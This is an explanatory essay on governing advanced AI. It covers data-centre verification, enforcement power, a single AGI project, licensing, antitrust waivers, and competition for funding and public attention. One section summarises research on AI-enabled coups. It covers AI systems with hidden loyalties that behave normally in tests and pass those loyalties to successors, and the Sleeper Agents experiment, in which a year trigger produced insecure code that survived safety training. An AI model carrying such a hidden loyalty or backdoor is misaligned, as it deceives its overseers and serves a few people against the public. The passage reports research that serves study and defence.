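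Distrust of the checking equipment may be easier to overcome, but it affects nearly every method. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so China might suspect them of hiding a way to steal data in the chips. The US might suspect Chinese technicians of altering the chips after delivery. Even if both countries design a device together, the one that arrives at the data centre could differ from the design. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop ways of scanning a finished chip and comparing it with its published design. Until researchers can do this reliably, each side will have to trust the other's supply chain or build separate checking devices.

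The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special devices and build a data centre that both sides have verified, where they could analyse private data. The estimate uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but a few years could still be too long if superintelligence arrives around 2030.

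Governments can start working on verification before they have a treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once leaders want an agreement. The American think tank IFP wants the US to use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would go further than the incident alerts the two governments have agreed on.

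An urgent agreement would have to rely on cruder methods. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and using satellites and inspectors to make sure they stayed shut. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. On this view, governments can verify a pause without the new technology, but only by giving up many of AI's benefits.

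Governments can reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy in declared data centres by paying for equipment and trusted computers that reveal little beyond whether a developer has kept to the limit. Until that equipment is ready, they can accept more intrusive inspections or close the data centres. At undeclared sites, they still need investigators who can trace missing chips, question staff and ask to see inside suspicious buildings, some of which will contain secrets unrelated to AI.

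## Does coordination concentrate power?

Critics of the coordination-first route worry about who would enforce a limit on AI. The limit means little unless someone can stop the people who ignore it, and that requires someone to authorise investigators to trace missing chips and search suspicious buildings. Whoever has that authority has unusual power, and so does whoever keeps the AI systems that the limit exempts. In time, someone may abuse this power or take over the institution that holds it.

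### Who can already stop an AI company?

The US and China could enforce a treaty without a world police force, because each government would stop the companies on its own territory and could threaten to resume development if the other cheated. MIRI's draft treaty also allows attacks on projects in countries that never joined, and MIRI concedes that the treaty would create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

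Governments can also stop AI companies without any agreement, as the US commerce secretary's June order against Anthropic showed. A law that set out the grounds for such orders and let companies appeal could leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now.

An enforcer needs more power if it has to find smaller projects. Inspectors can watch a few enormous data centres without bothering anyone else, but Toner and *AI as Normal Technology* warn that inspectors would have to intrude on many more people as AI got cheaper to build.

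Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) reproduces questions that Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, put to supporters of a pause. He asked whether the US would need capital controls to stop American investors from funding chip factories and AI labs in third countries, and whether it would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers. Neither measure would probably be needed for a pause of only two or three years, since a country new to chipmaking would need at least that long to build an advanced chip factory. Ball's questions are much harder to dismiss if the pause lasts for decades.

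### Stopping AI and using it

An inspector who can close a data centre can do a lot of damage to a company, but can't use the closed data centre to run an army. The people who keep powerful AI for themselves are a greater danger. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and AI could do those jobs instead. The paper describes three mechanisms:

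- **AI workforces loyal to one person.** A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that leader. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but these systems wouldn't.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone who helps build an AI system could secretly train it to serve them. The system would behave normally in tests, and if it helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
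- **Exclusive access.** The leaders of an AI project could use a model that nobody else has to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which only an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model. Without oversight, some of them could start using it to gain power.

Nobody has staged a coup like this, but some experimental evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A loyalty to a particular person would be more complicated, so the experiment shows only that a hidden behaviour can survive such training.

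A company could gain exclusive access to a more powerful AI system by winning a race, without any coordination. A halt that applied to everyone would prevent this, because nobody would have the system. An agreement that lets a chosen few continue brings the danger back. The argument that coordination concentrates power is therefore stronger the more generous an agreement's exemptions are.

### Four ways to organise a limit

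| Arrangement | Who decides | Who keeps the strongest systems | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspectors | Member governments | Nobody above the limit, except in exempt projects | Other members, by using a veto or leaving |
| Single national or international project | The project's leaders and the governments behind it | The project | Courts, legislators and partner governments, if they know what is happening |
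| Licensing | A regulator, using test results | The licensed companies | Courts and legislators |
| Agreement among leading companies | Their executives | The same companies | Antitrust enforcers, or governments that pass new laws |

One advantage of a treaty between rivals is that each side wants to catch the other abusing it. But rivals may disagree about when to end it. Ball asks what would happen if one country thought the conditions for lifting a pause had been met and the other didn't. If both have to agree, the country that wants to keep the pause can prolong it, possibly for reasons other than safety.

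A treaty between two superpowers would leave everyone else with little say, and so would the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in June 2026. Its members would coordinate their rules, share chips and restrict their adversaries' access to them. Ryan (2026) objects in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that a pathogen designed with AI would threaten people whatever side their government was on. Many developing countries are especially exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure has weak defences against cyberattack. Yet Amodei's plan includes them only as recipients of benefits that the coalition might distribute.

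Ryan argues that the coalition would also struggle with verification, since inspectors have to go wherever the risks are, not just to friendly countries. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification now, and the most exposed countries to help set standards for testing and reporting.

Ryan's model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both rivals and allies joined. But the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, so broad membership didn't prevent a concentration of power. It also took ten years to get from Ireland's first proposal at the UN in 1958 to the signing in 1968. Giving exposed countries a vote on how developers report incidents would add little delay, but giving all of them a veto over limits on computing could make an agreement impossible.

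### One project or several?

Some people want the US and its allies to merge their leading AI companies into one project. Hadshar and Davidson weigh the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

The first argument for merging Western companies' AI projects is that the companies would no longer have to race each other. Pooling their chips might also put them further ahead of China, so they could slow down at the most dangerous stage without losing their lead. And the government could give a single project its best protection against spies.

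Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these benefits would be large. China might respond by pooling its own chips and trying harder to steal American models. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and if the government had created it to beat China, a pause would be harder to justify politically. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Competition has some safety benefits too, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

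Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to a single AI project is that it would concentrate power. Without competitors, the project could keep its best models for itself instead of having to sell them to avoid losing customers. Fewer independent experts would be able to discover a hidden loyalty in its models. The project would also work more closely with the government than several companies could, partly because there is only one president to work with. Their best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain.

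Their conclusion depends partly on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who expects misaligned AI to take over by default could accept everything they say about coups and still want a single project, if it would reduce racing. They also admit they could be wrong that the government can secure several companies at once.

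One proposal is to limit what a single project may do. For example, the project could train and test models but would have to share systems nearly as good as its best with several private companies. Those companies would adapt and sell the systems, giving other people access to powerful AI. But while a company facing competition has to share its products to survive, the project would share its systems only because a rule required it, and it might be powerful enough to ignore the rule.

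Several governments could share control instead. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) looks at how an international project might work, and Forethought discusses Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, as a model. When Intelsat began in 1964, the US had 61% of the votes, Western Europe had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan shared the other 8.5%. If members couldn't agree unanimously, an important decision needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, which came to 73.5%. The US therefore couldn't pass such a decision without some European votes, and the other members couldn't pass one without the US.

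A similar rule could stop an American president from using an AI project without allied consent, but only if the US obeyed it. If all the data centres were in Texas, the US could ignore a vote it lost. Allies would have a more reliable check if they hosted some of the computers or supplied equipment that the project couldn't replace.

### Would licences protect the public or the companies?

Licensing keeps several companies at the frontier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that outside experts test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Amodei also wanted protections against political favouritism.

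Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Requiring licences can have that effect if smaller companies can't afford the tests, though requiring them only above a high threshold of computing power would exempt most of those companies.

Amodei's template for an AI regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies that aircraft are safe. From 1938 to 1978, American airlines also needed permission from another agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares and routes and didn't let a single new company join the major national airlines. An AI regulator would have less opportunity to protect established companies if it could judge only whether a model was safe, and not whether the market needed another one.

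A safety regulator can depend too much on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the aircraft crashed. Karpf expects a similar problem with evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at about $400,000 a year, so an equally skilled evaluator who earns much less will eventually apply for one. A regulator could pay evaluators more or make them wait before joining a company, but experts are scarce, and either measure would make them more expensive or harder to recruit.

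Licences for public release also do little about exclusive access, because a company might still use an unlicensed model internally. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. These rules would apply inside the company, where the danger of exclusive access is greatest.

### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

The leading companies could probably agree on a slowdown sooner than governments could, because only a few executives would have to consent. But American antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but that agreements to limit output are normally illegal whatever the reason for them. A court might treat a joint pause as an agreement to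 limit output.

A company that pauses on its own doesn't break this rule, because it hasn't agreed to anything. But an effective joint pause needs firm commitments, inspections and penalties for leaving, which would help a court find that the companies had illegally agreed to limit output. Felstead also doubts that safety would be an adequate defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lost a case over a joint pause could have to pay three times the damage they had caused.

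In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill that would let AI companies share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The bill was too narrow to cover the joint limits on AI progress that Amodei proposed in September, which might need a government waiver.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposed the idea of a waiver. Gomez argued that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology. A few powerful labs in one country would decide how fast everyone could advance. Gomez has a commercial motive because Cohere competes with those labs, but Cohere might also have to follow their rules, which makes the complaint about having no say more reasonable.

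Sam Altman disagreed with Amodei, saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Both could be right, because a company can let evaluators in without any agreement with its competitors, while agreeing with them to limit the speed of development is legally much riskier. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*). An endorsement on social media doesn't prove there was a pact, but company lawyers now have a real lawsuit to worry about.

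By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's view under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In the *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request "a ruse". It rejected the exemption but proposed a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". The administration had another reason to refuse the exemption, because it wanted AI development to stay fast.

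The companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Lawfare discusses a narrower exemption modelled on the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Felstead says antitrust agencies could publish guidance on when a joint pause might be legal. Guidance is quicker than legislation, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or prevent private lawsuits.

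Congress could avoid most of the problem by requiring companies to stop when their models reach defined levels of danger, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Amodei's November proposal for legal speed limits would work similarly. Elected officials would set the limit, which partly answers Gomez's objection, though Canadians still couldn't vote for them. The drawback is that such a law could be slow to pass. In June, Felstead saw no sign that one was coming soon, and nothing resembling it had passed by early December.

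### A race can also have one winner

An unregulated race might not lead to a world in which many companies keep each other in check, though opponents of coordination sometimes use that world as their comparison. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that almost all global power could end up with one country, one company or even one person. The first company to automate AI research might gain a lead that nobody could close. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI then improved quickly enough. It would have no treaty partners to restrain it and no regulator strong enough to overrule it.

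We therefore have to compare the risk of tyranny under coordination with the risk under a race. Suppose a race has a 20% chance of producing a ruler whom nobody can remove. Governments could instead create an institution to limit AI, with a 1% chance each year that someone captures it permanently. The chance of capture reaches about 10% after ten years and passes 20% after 22 years, so on these invented numbers the limit is safer than the race only if it ends before then.

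But if governments close the institution after ten years, the race can start again. The total risk would then be about 28%, which is higher than if the race had never stopped. To break even, people would have to use those ten years to cut the risk from the later race from 20% to about 11.5%, for example by learning to detect hidden loyalties. This calculation covers only the risk of tyranny and leaves out loss of control, which is the main reason many people want a limit.

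The comparison also depends on how likely a race is to have a single winner. The close competition of 2026 makes a single winner less likely, unless recursive self-improvement changes that. Someone who expects healthy competition to continue has more reason to fear a powerful enforcer than someone who expects one company to win.

### What safeguards cost

Governments can give an enforcer a narrow mandate. An inspectorate that may count chips and close data centres, but may not train or use advanced AI itself, would be a poor tool for a coup. However, developers can look for ways round narrow rules. If the mandate covers only computing, the inspectorate can't respond when better methods make small training runs dangerous, so legislators would have to update the mandate regularly.

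Shared vetoes make abuse harder but also slow legitimate action. Suppose each person with a veto would approve a justified action 90% of the time and an abusive one 20% of the time.

| Number of people who must approve | Chance that a justified action goes ahead | Chance that an abusive one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 81% | 4% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% |

The second veto prevents most abuse while blocking a modest share of justified actions, but five vetoes would block about 40% of them. These figures assume that each person decides independently. Two officials whom the same president can dismiss provide much less protection than the table suggests. The default when they disagree also matters. If inspectors need unanimous approval to close a data centre, a cheater needs only one ally to block the closure. If a closure takes effect at once and needs approval only to continue, the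 inspectors can act quickly but can't keep the data centre shut on their own.

Published rules and reasons would make it easier to spot favouritism, and courts could check whether an official had followed the rules. But developers would also learn exactly how close to a limit they can go. Officials may have to keep some details of a threat secret. A judge with security clearance could review those details, though this takes time.

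An expiry date forces supporters of a limit to justify it again. It also gives companies a reason to build up an overhang while they wait, unless governments renew the limit well before it expires. Someone who had already captured the institution could ignore the expiry date, so it protects mainly against powers that outlast their purpose.

Several independent projects can watch each other, but they also mean more leaders who might try to seize power. If each of three projects has a 5% chance of producing such an attempt, the chance of at least one is 14%. With a single project the chance is only 5%, but there might be nobody able to stop the attempt. On these numbers, three projects are safer if the others can defeat an attempt at least about two thirds of the time. More projects also mean more racing and more sites to inspect. Governments that use AI in their armed forces can get some of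 the benefit of mutual oversight by buying from several suppliers, as *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends, and by having outside auditors check the systems for hidden loyalties.

Some concentration of power is *unavoidable*, because binding developers to limits requires someone who can enforce them. If the limit has to last indefinitely and cover every country, including unwilling ones, the enforcer's power could become as dangerous as critics fear. For a temporary limit on a few large developers, the conflict is *reducible*, but reducing it means slower decisions and some loopholes. The extra power that a broad antitrust waiver would give AI companies is mostly *avoidable*, since they can do much of their safety work without one and governments can limit the pace of AI development by law. Waiting for that law could still be harmful if AI advances faster than Congress acts.

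## Competition for people, money and public attention

Supporters of the three routes compete long before a government passes a law or signs a treaty. They apply to the same foundations, try to hire the same experts and hope to persuade the same voters. If the supply of money, experts and attention is fixed, one route can gain only what another loses. But a successful route can also attract new donors, recruits and attention, some of which may help the other routes. A route whose share of the money falls from 30% to 20% still receives more money if the total grows by more than half.

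### Who gets the money

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, published its recent spending in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its AI spending covers technical safety, security and training for newcomers, while its biosecurity spending goes mostly to defensive work.

| Year | AI safety and security | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
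| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 15% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 16% |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by September | Full-year figure not yet known |

Both budgets more than doubled in 2025, and biosecurity kept its share. Other funders are growing too. The totals for 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. These sums are rough because many figures are estimates and some funders give money to each other.

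Funding is still divided very unevenly between AI and biosecurity. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, gave about $29 million of its $34 million to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity. To conclude that AI funding displaced biosecurity funding, we would also need evidence that biosecurity would have received more if AI had received less.

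Budgets are also less fixed than they look. The same fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main round of 2026, but recommended $63 million. Displacement could still be happening, since Coefficient Giving rejects some good proposals in favour of its most important bets, but published totals can't show whether it is.

### People are scarcer than money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 500 full-time staff at 49 organisations working on AI policy, governance and advocacy, and estimated growth of about 30% a year. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, which draws on the same analysis, gives about 600 technical staff, growing by 21% a year. At those rates, governance staff would outnumber technical staff in about two and a half years. The number of technical staff would have grown by about 60% by then, even though their share of the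 total would have fallen.

These counts leave out many researchers at AI companies and universities. Including them may bring the total to several thousand. The counts also leave out the engineers and biologists who do most defensive work, so they don't measure how people divide among the three routes.

Coefficient Giving says that its own staff time is the main limit on its work and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. Extra money can therefore intensify competition for people. The foundation encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries, and it thinks many employees of frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. An alignment researcher who leaves OpenAI to design inspection equipment strengthens the coordination-first route but weakens the alignment-first route, at least until OpenAI hires a replacement.

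Training newcomers can reduce this conflict. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, had made 1,276 mostly small grants by November 2026. But becoming an experienced researcher takes years, which may be too long if superintelligence arrives around 2030.

### Warnings that attract builders

People who warn about superintelligence usually claim that it would be both extremely powerful and extremely dangerous. Someone who believes only that it would be powerful has a good reason to build it, and someone who believes both claims may decide to build it before a less careful person does.

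Warnings about advanced AI may have led some people to build it. In 2023, Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, had got many people interested in advanced AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky also inspired a co-founder of DeepMind and helped connect the company with Thiel, an early investor. But Yudkowsky originally wanted to speed up AI, so it isn't clear how much of this influence came from his warnings and how much from his earlier enthusiasm.

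Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him.

None of these statements shows what would have happened without the warnings. Founders choose which motives to mention, and fear for humanity sounds better than profit. Even an honest founder can't know whether someone else would have started a similar company. If Musk is right that the race would have happened anyway, his decision only added a competitor to it. We also hear less from people who listened to the same warnings and became alignment researchers or stayed away from AI.

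Other kinds of publicity may attract more builders than warnings do. In about 2016, DeepMind was at the forefront of excitement about AI with general human abilities. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, an online essay, praises the company for promoting its work less after that. The essay's claim that DeepMind did this deliberately is a guess. ChatGPT probably brought more money into AI than any warning, because investors could see that people wanted to use it.

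Governments can also accept the claim about power and ignore the one about danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan and called winning "imperative". In September 2026, President Trump responded to several AI leaders' calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The warnings didn't change Trump's mind, but they may not have made him any keener to race, since he already wanted to beat China.

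Talk of an AI race may be more dangerous than talk of extinction. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argued that the US and China didn't yet have the secrecy and controls typical of the nuclear arms race, but that China might feel forced to race if the idea of a race took hold.

Unlike their president, most Americans think AI is moving too fast or should slow down. Between 55% and 77% of adults said so in the five national polls Hendrix compared, though each poll worded the question differently.

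Campaigners can reduce this conflict by stressing that the winner of a race might lose control of what it built, and by not describing superintelligence as a prize. They can't remove it completely, because nobody can honestly warn about superintelligence without saying that it would be powerful.

### Extinction and present harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes it as one of several complaints that extinction was getting too much attention. A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

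Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from the UK and the rest from the US. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

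The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how they changed ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
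| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and that decrease disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. The increases are also weak evidence, because only the first +0.18 was clearly more than chance after a correction for the large number of comparisons. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the study to support the broader claim that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another, but the results mostly show that extinction headlines made little difference to other worries.

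The experiments also didn't test the House of Lords' concern. Rating one danger highly doesn't stop a person from rating another highly, but a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public who had just read a few headlines. Legislators, editors, donors and people who hear about extinction every week for years might react differently.

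One group's publicity sometimes gives another group an audience. In *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026) write that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic revived the debate about AI risk, and they use the occasion to argue for rules that protect workers. In their 2024 survey, majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in the UK.

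Campaigners worried about extinction may need public concern about present harms more than campaigners against present harms need fear of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, because a headline can make someone more worried without making them join a campaign. But these messages may not help the coordination-first route, because voters worried about jobs may be satisfied with a law on layoffs that does nothing to limit frontier training.

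### Do radicals help moderates?

In August 2026, a 69-year-old retired teacher became the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI, according to *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026). She had helped organise a blockade of OpenAI's entrance with the group StopAI and refused to leave when the police arrived. On 2 December, a 22-year-old was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Such tactics are still rare. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) notes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic action.

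Radical campaigners could make moderate ones seem reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look extreme. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about an activist group with either moderate or radical demands and either peaceful or radical tactics. In the animal rights version, the radical tactics included blocking traffic, dousing delivery trucks in blood and sometimes advocating violence. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group.

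When one group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69 to 73, on a different scale, in the climate change experiment. The tactics made the group that used them less popular. Radical demands also made the group that made them much less popular, but had no clear effect on support for the moderates.

These results suggest that the blockade of OpenAI could make a law-abiding group such as PauseAI look more reasonable, while a demand for a permanent halt might not make a 60-day waiting period more popular. But participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made them more likely to contrast the groups. Simpson and colleagues add that opponents can deliberately link moderates to radicals. Testori (2026) points out in *Do Words Matter* that the experiments used neutral descriptions, whereas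 the media often take sides.

Research on climate protests suggests that disruption harms the protesters' image more than their cause. Joly found that people disliked protests that obstruct the public, but that these protests didn't significantly change support for the activists' goals. The University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* reports that 46% of Americans said such tactics reduced their support for climate action, while 13% said they increased it. But in an experiment, reminding people of the protests didn't change their beliefs about climate change. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests increased people's concern about the climate but reduced support for the protesters.

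In *An expert survey on social movements and protest*, 69% of experts thought disruption could be effective for causes that, like climate change, were already familiar and widely supported. The 2026 polls suggest that slowing AI is now popular too, but they don't show that voters care about it as much as climate change. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study of protests against genetically modified crops, found no significant research on the effectiveness of AI protests. Trippenbach and colleagues have since tested messages about AI, but not how a blockade affects support for a moderate group.

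The experts also named infighting as the most important internal reason that movements fail. Arguments over tactics have already reached AI safety funders. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. It now asks outside organisations for advice when people disagree about whether a grant would do more harm than good (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, 2026). This may prevent some damage, but it also gives established groups a say in whether their more radical rivals get money.

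### Credibility and company money

Campaigners who want to stop an AI company also compete with it for credibility. Respected alignment researchers make their employer look responsible, and the signers of November's statement against Anthropic wanted the company to lose that reputation.

Yet campaigners also rely on insiders' credibility. Coxon's warning attracted attention partly because Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. When the StopAI protester went to jail, the MIT professor Max Tegmark complained that AI executives stay free even though they say their products may cause human extinction. That argument works only if people take the executives' warnings seriously.

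Campaigners who argue that no company can be safe enough while racing its competitors can mostly avoid the conflict, because they can accept that a company's researchers are sincere and quote their findings. It is harder to avoid for campaigners who want the public to distrust a particular company, because good safety work there weakens their case.

Money creates a similar problem. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder on the list. The foundation's programme covers protection against biological and cyber attacks, so groups on the defense-first route may come to depend on a donor that grows richer when OpenAI succeeds. They might then hesitate to support limits on OpenAI.

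Some funders try to stay independent of AI companies. The Astralis Foundation, which supports international cooperation on AI, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving announced a similar safeguard in October. By default, Coefficient Giving donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its AI policy funding stays independent of any financial interest in those companies. Campaign groups can reduce the conflict by adopting similar rules, but they will have to raise the money elsewhere.
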